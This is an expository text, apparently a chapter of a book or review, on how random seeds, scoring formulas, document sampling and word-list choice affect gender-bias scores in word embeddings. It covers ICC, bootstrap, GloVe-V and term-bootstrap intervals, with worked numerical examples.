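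In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) trained three skip-gram models with identical settings on English fiction from 1900 to 1904 and counted how often all three agreed on a word's nearest neighbour. The models agreed for 11 per cent of words after one pass over the text (the default in Apache Spark), 33 per cent after five passes and 40 per cent after ten. With a much larger sample of fiction from 2005 to 2009, agreement rose from 36 per cent after one pass to 57 per cent after ten. The three models had almost the same accuracy on standard tests, so good accuracy does not show that a word's neighbours are stable.

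### What a downloaded embedding hides

Fixing the seed hides the variation between training runs, and so does downloading pretrained vectors. Hellrich and Hahn call the resulting consistency "faux reliability" because a fixed distortion has replaced a random one. A downloaded file is one of many that the same software could have produced from the same text. Two teams that score this file with the same words and formula will get the same score, but neither will learn how much it would change with another seed.

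The score of a single embedding file is enough for an engineer who plans to use that file. Treating the score as evidence about the text, or about GloVe as a method, also requires scores from models trained with other seeds.

Another option is to use a method without random starting vectors, such as SVD-PPMI, which Hellrich and Hahn (2017) recommend in *Don't Get Fooled by Word Embeddings*. It builds a table of pointwise mutual information and compresses it with matrix algebra. On 645 German texts, mostly literary and scholarly works of the nineteenth century, three runs of SVD-PPMI gave the same neighbours. Three runs of skip-gram gave different neighbours even for *Herz* (heart). In two of them the closest neighbours were negative words such as *schmerzen* (pain), and in the third they were more positive, such as *herzen* (to caress).

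However, Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that a method of this type gave the most variable cosines of the four they tested. Their version dropped common words at random, and they had removed the software's fixed seed so that the variation would show. Runs can therefore agree perfectly because the software uses a fixed seed that the user never sees.

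### Three formulas for the gender score of a word

Du and colleagues tested how much random seeds and scoring formulas change gender bias scores. They used 2014 posts from two Reddit forums, AskScience (about 158 million words) and AskHistorians (about 137 million), and the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. They report about 527 million words for WikiText-103, although the number in its name refers to a size of roughly 103 million. For each corpus they trained 32 skip-gram models and 32 GloVe models with different seeds, 192 models in total. They then scored words using 23 defining pairs, such as *he–she* and *uncle–aunt*, and three formulas.

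The simplest is the cosine difference, cos(w, m) − cos(w, f), which is WEAT's association score with one word on each side. Here w is the target word, and m and f are the male and female members of a defining pair. A positive score means a male lean, as it does for the other two formulas. The second formula is the relational inner product association (RIPA), which Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proposed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*:

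RIPA = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

RIPA is the length of the projection of the word vector w onto the line from f to m. Unlike a cosine, it grows with the length of w. With several word pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the first principal component of the differences between paired vectors, much as in direct bias, while Du and colleagues score each pair separately and average the scores.

Ethayarajh and colleagues keep the length because training fits dot products, and dividing by length discards some of what the model learned about which words occur together. A word that goes equally well with *he* and *she* should have the same dot product with both. Its cosines with them will still differ if one of the two vectors is longer, and length varies with word frequency. For example, let *he* be (4, 0), *she* be (0, 2) and the word be (1, 2). Both dot products are 4, so RIPA is 0. The cosines are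 0.45 and 0.89, so the cosine difference is −0.45, a clear female lean. If the word is (1, 1.5) instead, the two scores have opposite signs, with a RIPA of 0.22 and a cosine difference of −0.28.

The argument assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly, but real vectors with a few hundred dimensions do not. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the problem to go unnoticed with gender words, since pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most corpora. But *he* is far more common than *she* in English Wikipedia, so the problem may affect this pair.

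The last formula, the neighbourhood metric, counts neighbours:

neighbourhood metric = (number of male neighbours − number of female neighbours) / k

The neighbours are the k words closest to w (k = 100 in this study). Each counts as male or female according to the sign of its cosine difference, so a neighbour that barely leans male counts as much as *uncle*. A word with 60 male and 40 female neighbours scores 0.2.

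### How to put a number on reliability

Du and colleagues borrowed their method from psychology, where researchers have long checked whether questionnaires give consistent results. They looked at agreement across seeds (test-retest reliability), across the three formulas (inter-rater consistency), and across words that should measure the same thing (internal consistency).

The first two use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Imagine a table of scores with n rows, one for each word, and k columns, one for each seed. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in the table comes from real differences between the rows. For seeds, the version is

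ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

R is k times the variance of the row averages, and C is n times the variance of the column averages. E is the mean square of what remains after we remove the row and column averages.

Suppose *nurse*, *clerk* and *pilot* score −0.3, 0 and 0.3 with one seed, and −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 with another. The second seed adds 0.1 to every score, so E is 0. R is 0.18 and C is 0.015, which gives an ICC of 0.18/0.19, or 0.95. If the words differ only a tenth as much, scoring −0.03, 0 and 0.03 with the first seed, and the second seed again adds 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.15, although the seed has had the same effect. A high ICC therefore means that seed noise is small compared with the differences between rows. It does not measure how far a score is likely to move, so a report meant to show this should give the standard deviation across seeds.

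For formulas, Du and colleagues first averaged the scores over the 32 seeds and then used a version without the column term:

ICC(3,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E)

Adding a constant to every score in a column does not lower this coefficient, so it would be 1 in both examples. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

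The team put target words in the rows when judging a defining pair, and the 23 defining pairs in the rows when judging a single target word. The coefficient for *nurse* therefore shows whether *nurse* keeps the same pattern of scores across the pairs from one seed to the next, which is only indirect evidence about the stability of its average score.

Internal consistency uses Cronbach's alpha. For a list of t words,

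alpha = t/(t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

If the words' scores rise and fall together as the defining pair changes, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the scores are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Eight equally variable words reach the usual threshold of 0.7 with an average correlation of about 0.23, while 23 defining pairs need an average of only 0.09. Passing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the pairs are interchangeable.

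### Agreement across seeds and across formulas

Du and colleagues found that most target words and defining pairs had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.6 across random seeds, whichever scoring formula they used. Rare words were less reliable. For skip-gram on WikiText-103, the ICC fell below 0.5 for about one of the 10,000 most frequent English words (0.01 per cent), compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as *boy–girl* were more reliable than their plurals.

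This reliability is compatible with the unstable neighbours that Hellrich and Hahn found. A tiny change in two cosines can decide which word comes first in a list of neighbours, whereas a gender score depends on the size of the cosines and is usually averaged over many pairs of fairly common words. The neighbourhood metric does use neighbours, but it counts 100 of them and ignores their order, and it was about as reliable across seeds as the cosine difference.

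The three formulas agreed poorly for most target words and most defining pairs. Du and colleagues suggest that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias. But they also report high correlations between the formulas' scores for target words: 0.92 for the cosine difference and RIPA, 0.90 for the cosine difference and the neighbourhood metric, and 0.84 for RIPA and the neighbourhood metric.

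Differences in scale may explain part of the low agreement between formulas. If one formula gives three words scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is 1 but the ICC(3,1) is only 0.20. RIPA has no fixed maximum, whereas the neighbourhood metric cannot exceed 1. Du and colleagues describe agreement in terms of "normalised magnitude", so they may have rescaled the scores first, but the formulas they print include no such step. The low coefficients show that values from different formulas are not interchangeable, but they are weaker evidence that the formulas would rank words differently.

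Internal consistency was mostly acceptable, though it varied with the topic and the corpus. The team tested six lists of eight words from Caliskan and colleagues. The list for *math* was highly consistent in AskScience, but in AskHistorians its alpha was low and depended heavily on the algorithm and formula. In WikiText-103, the words for *family* were much more consistent than those for *math*. A list that is consistent in one corpus may therefore need to be checked again in another.

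A regression then showed which factors were associated with high or low reliability for target words. The percentages in the table are shares of the variation in the reliability coefficients, not in the bias scores.

| Factor | Reliability across seeds | Consistency across formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the word (and, for seeds, the formula) | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Embedding algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
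| Unexplained | 48.2% | 48.4% |

The stability of a word's own vector was the strongest single predictor of how reliable its score was across seeds. Du and colleagues measured this stability by rotating one model to match another as closely as possible and taking the cosine between the word's two vectors. The choice of formula accounted for only 0.4 per cent.

The algorithm matters far more for agreement between formulas, so a team that checks its finding with a second formula may get a different answer with GloVe than with skip-gram. However, the 18 and 43 per cent come from only two algorithms, which were also trained with different settings. Skip-gram used a window of 5 and five passes, while GloVe used a window of 15 and fifteen passes. The small share for the corpus comes from only three English corpora, all from the internet.

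### What stable reliability means for the 2019 warning

In an appendix, Du and colleagues retrained skip-gram on AskHistorians with three passes instead of five, and separately with 100 dimensions instead of 300. The reliability coefficients changed, but the overall trends stayed the same, with scores still agreeing fairly well across random seeds and poorly across scoring formulas.

This result partly eases the concern that Mirzaev and colleagues raised about hyper-parameters. Changing the settings does not always make a bias score unreliable, and for common words a careful team can expect broadly the same pattern when it retrains with a new seed. But the appendix compares the reliability of scores at 100 and 300 dimensions, not the scores themselves. Direct bias could be high for every seed at 100 dimensions and low for every seed at 300, and the reliability coefficients would be excellent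 in both cases. The result is consistent with the 2019 advice to compare corpora under one fixed configuration, but it does not justify comparing scores across configurations. It also covers only two changes of settings, for one algorithm on one corpus.

### Resampling the documents

Retraining with new seeds uses the same text each time. But researchers who use embeddings to study a culture or an institution usually have only some of the relevant text, and different documents might have given a different score. Antoniak and Mimno therefore treat the corpus as a sample and use a bootstrap to estimate how much the choice of documents affects the score. From a corpus of N documents, they draw N at random with replacement, so some documents appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear. They train a new model on this sample and repeat the process.

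They compared the bootstrap with two other set-ups, one that kept the documents in the same order for every run and one that only shuffled them. For each set-up, they trained 50 models with each of four algorithms on each of six corpora. The corpora came from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and opinions of US federal appeals courts, and were much smaller than the usual training sets. They then measured the standard deviation of cosines across the 50 models.

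Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling added little to the variation the algorithms already produced, while the bootstrap consistently added more. Variation was greater with smaller corpora and longer documents. A long document can contain nearly all the uses of a rare word, such as a defendant's name, so a sample that omits that document has very few uses of the word. Resampling single sentences gave less variation, but this may understate the uncertainty because sentences from one document are not independent.

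The effect can change what a researcher would conclude. In court opinions from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, the nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* related to viability and abortion in one bootstrap sample, and to prisons and family visits in another. No word appeared in the ten nearest neighbours for all seven samples. The seed results suggest that nearest neighbours are less stable than averaged gender scores, so these lists probably exaggerate how much bias scores vary between samples. Antoniak and Mimno did not calculate bias scores, but a researcher can use the same procedure to measure their spread by computing direct bias or WEAT for each retrained model.

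They recommend averaging over about 20 bootstrap samples. Averaging makes the published figure easier to reproduce, but it cannot make up for documents that the corpus never contained. The spread of scores across the samples shows the uncertainty this causes. Twenty samples give a rough standard deviation, but a 95 per cent interval read directly from the sorted scores needs many more, because with only twenty it would depend almost entirely on the lowest and highest scores.

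The spread across bootstrap samples also includes seed noise if each model is trained with a new seed. Training on the unchanged corpus with different seeds measures that noise. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across bootstrap samples and 0.03 across seeds alone, and the effects of seeds and document sampling are independent, document sampling contributes a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04.

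### GloVe-V: an interval from a single model

Retraining a model dozens of times takes a lot of computation. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) present GloVe-V, a method that needs less computation and measures a different kind of uncertainty. It estimates how precisely the word counts in a corpus determine each GloVe vector. If a word occurs thousands of times with many neighbours, the counts determine its vector precisely, but for a rare surname, many different vectors could fit the counts almost equally well.

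The method starts from a trained GloVe model and holds all the context vectors and constants fixed. For a single word i, GloVe's equation then becomes an ordinary weighted regression:

log Xᵢⱼ − bᵢ − cⱼ = wᵢ · vⱼ + error

Each context word j that occurs near word i supplies one observation. The numbers in its context vector vⱼ are the predictors, and the numbers in the word vector wᵢ are the coefficients. The weights are GloVe's own, f(X) = (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A context word that occurs only once near word i gets a weight of about 0.03.

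Regression theory then supplies the uncertainty. The first step is to estimate the error variance for word i from how badly the model misses its counts:

σᵢ² = (sum over j of f(Xᵢⱼ) × missⱼ²) / (number of contexts − number of dimensions)

where missⱼ is the gap between the two sides of the regression equation. The covariance matrix of the word vector is

Σᵢ = σᵢ² × (sum over j of f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼ vⱼᵀ)⁻¹

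In one dimension, this is the error variance divided by a weighted sum of squares. More contexts and higher counts increase the sum, which reduces the uncertainty. The full matrix also shows in which directions the vector's position is uncertain.

The last step carries this uncertainty into a score. One way is the delta method, which approximates the score by a straight line near its estimated value. If dᵢ lists how fast the score changes as each number in vector i changes, then

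variance of the score ≈ sum over words i of dᵢᵀ Σᵢ dᵢ

If a vector of length L has cosine c with a fixed second vector, the gradient of c with respect to the first vector has length √(1 − c²)/L. For example, if c is 0.3, L is 5, and each number in the first vector has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.954/5 × 0.5, or about 0.095. Its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.49.

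The other way is to repeatedly draw new vectors from the estimated distributions and recompute the score for each draw. This works better for WEAT when the effect size is close to its maximum, because the delta method gives a symmetric interval that can extend past that maximum.

### What GloVe-V shows about bias scores

Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to the twentieth-century part of the Corpus of Historical American English, with 300-dimensional vectors. They ran three WEAT tests that compared male and female names or terms. The career and family test gave the highest effect size, but the difference was significant only against mathematics and arts (p < 0.001), not against science and arts (p = 0.11). Ranking the tests by score alone would have put career and family clearly first.

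They also measured how much closer Asian surnames lie than white surnames to 20 words that describe people as outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. Earlier studies usually dropped rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable. With GloVe-V, the team could keep them because the confidence interval reflects the extra uncertainty. The score was higher for frequent surnames than for the full list, so dropping rare surnames had exaggerated the measured bias. This is probably because frequent surnames tend to belong to historical figures such as Mao. The team also estimated the score separately for each decade and found no significant trend.

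GloVe-V takes much less computation than a document bootstrap because it needs only one model and some matrix algebra. Vallebueno and colleagues ran a document bootstrap with 100 models, each taking about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores, or about 67 hours in total if run one after another.

The two methods also gave different standard errors on 1,600 random word pairs. A word that occurs rarely, but in the same way in many documents, can look stable in the bootstrap even though few counts determine its vector. A word that is very common in only a few documents can have a precise vector under GloVe-V but still vary widely in the bootstrap, because many samples leave out most of those documents.

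### Where GloVe-V falls short

GloVe-V works only for GloVe and requires the table of word counts, which people who download vectors rarely have. It also describes only the word vector, while standard GloVe files contain the sum of the word and context vectors. Its intervals therefore do not apply to scores computed from those files, even if the corpus is the same.

The regression needs more contexts than dimensions. In a relatively small corpus of *New York Times* articles, Vallebueno and colleagues could compute variances for 96 per cent of words with 50 dimensions, but only 36 per cent with 300. They suggest using fewer dimensions for small corpora. This lets researchers compute more confidence intervals, but it also changes the score, for the reasons that worried Mirzaev and colleagues.

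The most serious objection is that the approach treats the fixed context vectors as known when they are also estimates, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Yrjänäinen and colleagues argue that the approach is not rigorous for this reason, and also criticise its failure on rare words, which make up most of any vocabulary. Their alternative is a Gibbs sampler for a probabilistic version of skip-gram. It repeatedly draws plausible word vectors given the context vectors, then plausible context vectors given the word vectors, so the draws reflect uncertainty in both.

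In simulations where the true values were known, 89.4 to 90.1 per cent of the sampler's 90 per cent intervals contained the true probability that two words occur together. For a faster approximation, mean-field variational inference, the share was as low as 79.5 per cent. The simulations had at most 200 words and 20 dimensions. For 603 films from a set of movie ratings, in 100 dimensions, the sampler produced one draw about every 37 seconds, so 2,000 draws would take about 21 hours. Yrjänäinen and colleagues did not test a bias score, and on speeches from the US Congress they kept only the 5,000 most common words, which would exclude many of the surnames that bias researchers care about.

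### Which interval fits which claim

The right method depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to.

| Method | What changes between repetitions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | random choices in training | Would the same text and settings give this score again? |
| Document bootstrap | the documents, and usually the seed | Would similar documents from the same source give this score? |
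| GloVe-V | the word vectors, with context vectors fixed | How precisely do the counts in this corpus determine the score? |
| Gibbs sampler | word and context vectors | The same question for skip-gram, without fixing the context vectors |

Vallebueno and colleagues prefer GloVe-V for significance tests because the document bootstrap assumes that the corpus is a random sample from a larger population, which may be hard to define. This is a good reason when the corpus is complete and the claim concerns only the texts in it, as in a study of every opinion a court issued in five years. But most studies of bias use a corpus to draw conclusions about a wider culture. A claim about American attitudes in the twentieth century, for example, covers much more than the books and newspapers in one collection, and a GloVe-V interval leaves out the uncertainty about which texts the collection happens to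 include. The document bootstrap is better for such claims, although it takes more computation and cannot correct for a kind of text that is missing altogether.

GloVe-V does not account for variation between seeds either, because it starts from the context vectors of one run. A team with a modest budget could train a handful of GloVe models with different seeds and compute a GloVe-V interval for each. If the scores differ by more than the intervals suggest, the intervals are too narrow. All of these methods also treat the word lists as fixed, so none provides the interval under term sampling that Mirzaev and colleagues asked for.

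## How the choice of words changes the score, and how to put an interval on it

After fixing the corpus, the training settings and the random seed, an analyst still has to choose which words to measure. Mirzaev and colleagues asked for an interval under term sampling because nobody can defend one word list as the correct one. Another analyst might have chosen *aunt–uncle* instead of *gal–guy*, or left *nurse* off the list of occupations, and would have got a different score. A published score is therefore one draw from the sampling distribution of scores over all the word lists that could have been drawn.

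The idea is older than word embeddings. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment from the 1960s, in which two experimenters want to know whether nouns or verbs score higher on a language task. Each draws a few nouns and verbs at random and tests people on them. One finds that nouns score significantly higher, and the other finds that verbs do. Their arithmetic is correct, but both have assumed that other nouns and verbs would have given the same result.

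### How much one defining pair matters

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much gender scores depend on the defining pair. They scored 320 professions with one pair at a time, using the 300-dimensional Google News vectors and the ten defining pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Their measures were the cosine difference (which they treat as equivalent to direct bias with a single pair), RIPA and the neighbourhood metric.

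To compare the pairs, they counted each one as a judge that labels every profession male or female, and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The table shows the agreement between the ten pairs and two similar comparisons averaged over the pairs. In one, the team capitalised the defining pair (*She–He* instead of *she–he*), and in the other, they replaced each profession with its plural.

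| Formula | Kappa between the ten pairs | Kappa, pair and capitalised pair | Kappa, singular and plural profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Neighbourhood metric | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Only about a quarter of the professions were biased in the same direction for all ten pairs with the cosine difference or RIPA, and fewer than 15 per cent were with the neighbourhood metric. *Professor* scored as male with some pairs and female with others. *Surgeon* had a male RIPA score with *she–he* and a female one with *woman–man*. Even when *she–he* was used for both words, the cosine difference was male for *surgeon* and female for *surgeons*.

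Kappa counts a change from 0.01 to −0.01 as a full disagreement, so it could exaggerate the problem for words with scores near zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the changes. They scored about 48,000 common words with all ten pairs and used the standard deviation of those scores as a threshold (0.053 for the cosine difference). Switching pairs moved a profession's score by more than this in 66 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the formula. Two unrelated draws from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48 per cent of the time, so the professions' scores must vary more than those of ordinary words. The threshold is therefore low for professions, which makes the effect of switching pairs look larger than it is. A shift of 0.053 is still large next to the direct bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for the same vectors.

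The choice of word pair also mattered more than the choice between the two most similar formulas, the cosine difference and RIPA. When the pair was held fixed, these two formulas agreed on direction with a kappa of 0.83.

Much of the disagreement follows from the angles between the pairs' difference vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that these vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 across the ten pairs. This is very high for word vectors, since differences between random words average zero, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If words pointed in random directions, two difference vectors 60 degrees apart would give opposite signs to a third of them (60/180). Agreement would then be two thirds, against one half by chance, which gives a kappa of (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 0.33. With the cosine difference, kappa for the professions was 0.45, so the pairs agree on professions only somewhat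 better than they would on words with no connection to gender.

Some scores were also wrong for words whose correct gender label is known. On 26 animal names such as *lioness* and *rooster*, the cosine difference matched the animal's sex with an average kappa of 0.42. On 58 words for traits that a standard psychological inventory classes as masculine or feminine, the average was 0.17, and *woman–man* did no better than chance. *Mother–father* did best on the traits, at 0.45, but was among the worst pairs on the animals.

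These results apply to scores from a single pair. Combining ten pairs into one direction, as direct bias does, averages out some of each pair's peculiarities. The remaining variation depends on the pairs and has to be measured.

### Where word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. They call the lists seed sets, a term unrelated to random seeds. They sorted the sources they could identify for these lists into seven groups, and some papers used sources from several groups.

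| Source of the words | Papers (of 18) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the corpus under study | 7 | unsuitable words slip in without a manual check |
| Re-used from earlier bias research | 7 | words may have another meaning or frequency in the new corpus |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 | earlier validation may not carry over |
| Picked by hand | 5 | the researchers' own biases |
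| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | earlier validation may not carry over |
| Crowd-workers | 2 | popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Census and other population data | 2 | mostly American, with crude categories |

Some word lists contain the association they are supposed to detect. One list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so it will lean female in almost any corpus. A list for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*. Other lists barely differ from the lists they are compared with. For example, *Harris* and *Robinson* appear on both sides of a comparison of Black and white surnames.

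Antoniak and Mimno measured this kind of overlap with a score they call coherence. They computed a direction between two word lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and took the difference between the two lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, the lists for career and family scored 0.93, and the two lists of surnames scored 0.05. A bias score can still be computed from those surnames, even though the direction between them captures almost nothing about race.

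The choice of list can also change a finding. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels or reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively. They took six lists of female words from published papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. In the romance reviews, the six lists gave similar results. In the history and biography reviews they varied widely, so the scholar would find a clear difference between the genres with some lists and none with others. Part of this disagreement comes from the lists' different purposes, which a reader could not tell from the label "female words" alone. One of the six contains stereotypically female occupations such as *nanny*, while the others contain words like *woman* and *sister*.

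The way words are paired also matters when a metric uses the first principal component of the differences between pairs. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten standard gender pairs, so that *woman* might be paired with *his*. Shuffling does not change the average of the ten differences, which is always the average female vector minus the average male vector. It does change the first principal component, because a difference such as *mother* minus *he* reflects the contrast between family words and pronouns as well as gender. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the original pairs gave one dominant component that separated female from male words. After shuffling, no component dominated and the separation was much less clear. For words about social class, though, shuffled pairs gave a stronger first component than deliberate pairs such as *richest–poorest*.

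Antoniak and Mimno had difficulty gathering the lists. Some existed only in program code, some projects gave contradictory versions in different places, and for one paper they never found the full list. They ask researchers to publish every word, the reason for choosing it and a definition of the concept, and to label each list so that readers can match it to an experiment. They also recommend tracing where a borrowed list came from and comparing its results with those from alternative lists.

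### What a reproduction confirmed

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the published description. They confirmed that lists with the same label give different scores and that shuffling the pairs can degrade the gender direction. They also reviewed the 18 papers again and agreed with the classification of sources.

Antoniak and Mimno found that the first principal component explains less of the variation between two word lists when the lists resemble each other. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* vectors, but in the book reviews the relationship was nearly absent or slightly reversed.

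The original code was not public, so the replicators wrote to Antoniak to ask about missing hyper-parameters, how the text was processed, how the random word lists were generated, and which of the two metrics produced each result. They also asked how to combine results from 20 bootstrapped models when some models lacked some of the words. The paper and the emails gave inconsistent cut-offs for rare words, so the replicators trained models with cut-offs of 0, 10 and 100, but they never matched the original vocabulary sizes. For Wikipedia they counted about 228,000 different words, while the original paper reported 547,000. Their count was closer to the official figure for that data set. The general conclusions held. The original paper's main recommendation was better documentation, but it left out details that anyone would need to recover its exact scores.

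### The term bootstrap, step by step

Trying other people's lists shows that the words matter, but it does not give an interval for a particular score. The term bootstrap does. It resembles the document bootstrap, except that it redraws the words and leaves the vectors alone, so there is nothing to retrain. For direct bias, with K defining pairs and n neutral words, it works as follows:

1. Draw K pairs at random from the K defining pairs, with replacement. Keep the two words of each pair together.
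2. Recompute the gender direction from the drawn pairs.
3. Draw n words from the n neutral words, with replacement.
4. Compute the direct bias of the drawn words along the new direction. A word drawn twice counts twice.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and sort the resulting scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) considers 1,000 repetitions adequate for a rough interval and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. With 327 words in 300 dimensions, 10,000 repetitions take about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

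The score to publish is still the one from the full lists. As Hesterberg explains, resampled scores centre on the observed score, not on the unknown true one, so averaging them does not improve the estimate. Comparing their average with the original score is still a useful check. If the two are not close, the formula is probably biased for lists of this length, and a percentile interval contains that bias twice, once from the original sample and once from the resampling.

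For WEAT, the analyst draws from each of the four lists separately and keeps every list at its original length. The check on the average matters more here because repeated words make a target list look more uniform than it is, and the effect size divides by a standard deviation that includes the variation within each target list. With eight words in each target list, the variance within the lists falls by an eighth on average, which alone would raise an effect size of 1.50 to about 1.54.

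### A worked example

Suppose a list has five neutral words whose absolute cosines with the gender direction are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14. Their average, the direct bias, is 0.08. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.009, so the sample standard deviation is √(0.009/4) = 0.047, and the standard error of the average is 0.047/√5 = 0.021. For five observations, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, so the 95 per cent interval is 0.08 ± 0.059, or 0.02 to 0.14, which is as wide as the range of the data.

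Five words allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 different draws, so the bootstrap can use them all. The middle 95 per cent of the averages lie between 0.044 and 0.116, or 0.08 ± 0.036. This interval is much narrower than the t interval. It is too narrow because resampled data vary a little less than the population, and because the percentiles are not adjusted for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five words. By Hesterberg's figures, an interval of about this width misses the true average roughly 15 per cent of the time instead of 5, even when the data follow a bell curve.

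If the list had 327 words, as many as Bolukbasi and colleagues used, and the spread stayed the same, the standard error would drop to 0.047/√327 = 0.0026 and the interval would narrow to ±0.005, or 0.075 to 0.085. At this length, the t interval and the percentile interval are practically the same.

For short lists, Hesterberg widens the interval by using percentiles further out in the tails. With ten observations, he replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.86th and 99.14th, and with five, he uses the 0.1th and 99.9th. He derived these values for averages, so they are only a rough guide for a gender direction. The relevant sample size is the length of each list, not the total number of words, so a study with a large sample of 327 occupations still has a very small sample of defining pairs if it uses only ten.

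### What resampling the pairs adds

Both intervals in the example hold the gender direction fixed, so they show only how much the score depends on which occupations are on the list. They leave out any uncertainty from the choice of the ten pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that choice is open to question.

A simplified calculation shows how far the direction can move. It assumes that the ten difference vectors have equal length and that any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. A bootstrap draw of ten pairs contains 6.5 different pairs on average, and the direction computed from it typically lies about 17 degrees from the original. If a word has a cosine of 0.08 with the original direction and 0.10 with the direction of the tilt, its new cosine is 0.08 × cos 17° + 0.10 × sin 17°, or 0.106. If the tilt goes the opposite way, the new cosine is 0.047.

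When the pairs are redrawn, some words' scores rise and others fall. These changes only partly cancel across a long list, because every word is measured against the same new direction. For example, a draw that happens to contain *mother–father* and *daughter–son* several times may raise the scores of all the caring professions together. Adding more occupations to the list cannot average this away, so an interval of ±0.005 from 327 words is likely too narrow as a statement about word choice in general. Running the bootstrap three times, redrawing only the neutral words, then only the pairs, then both, shows which list contributes more to the uncertainty.

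### Comparing two corpora on the same words

Researchers usually want to know whether one corpus is more biased than another. When both scores use the same words, checking whether the two corpora's intervals overlap can give the wrong answer in either direction. In the table, corpus A has the five cosines from the worked example. Corpora B and C have the same average and the same interval, because C has B's five values in reverse order.

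| Word | A | B | A − B | C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 95% interval | ±0.059 | ±0.057 | ±0.007 | ±0.057 | ±0.116 |

The separate intervals for A and B overlap almost completely, yet every word scores higher in A, and the interval for the difference (0.007 to 0.021) excludes zero. Against C, the same average difference of 0.014 is lost in the noise. The general rule, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to language models that answer the same test questions, is

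variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If words that score high in one corpus also score high in the other, the covariance is positive, and the difference between the two averages is more certain than their separate intervals imply. Readers cannot calculate the covariance from the published averages and intervals alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about test results, where nobody can reconstruct the uncertainty of the difference from the averages once the item-by-item scores are gone.

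To get an interval for the difference between two corpora, the analyst resamples the words jointly. Each repetition draws one set of pairs and one set of neutral words and uses them for both corpora. The analyst computes the gender direction separately in each set of vectors, because the two spaces have unrelated axes, and then subtracts one score from the other. The percentiles of these differences give the interval. If the score of every word is published, other researchers can later resample the neutral words to make the comparison with their own corpus, but they would need the vectors to resample the pairs.

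### The Reddit comparison

Mirzaev and colleagues applied the term bootstrap to several online corpora, redrawing both the pairs and the neutral words. The resulting variation was large compared with the differences between the corpora's average scores. In Reddit comments, using 200-dimensional GloVe vectors, the politics forum has a higher bias score than the pictures forum, but the difference is probably not significant (p > 0.5). The programming forum scores higher than politics, and word choice is unlikely to explain that difference (p < 0.001).

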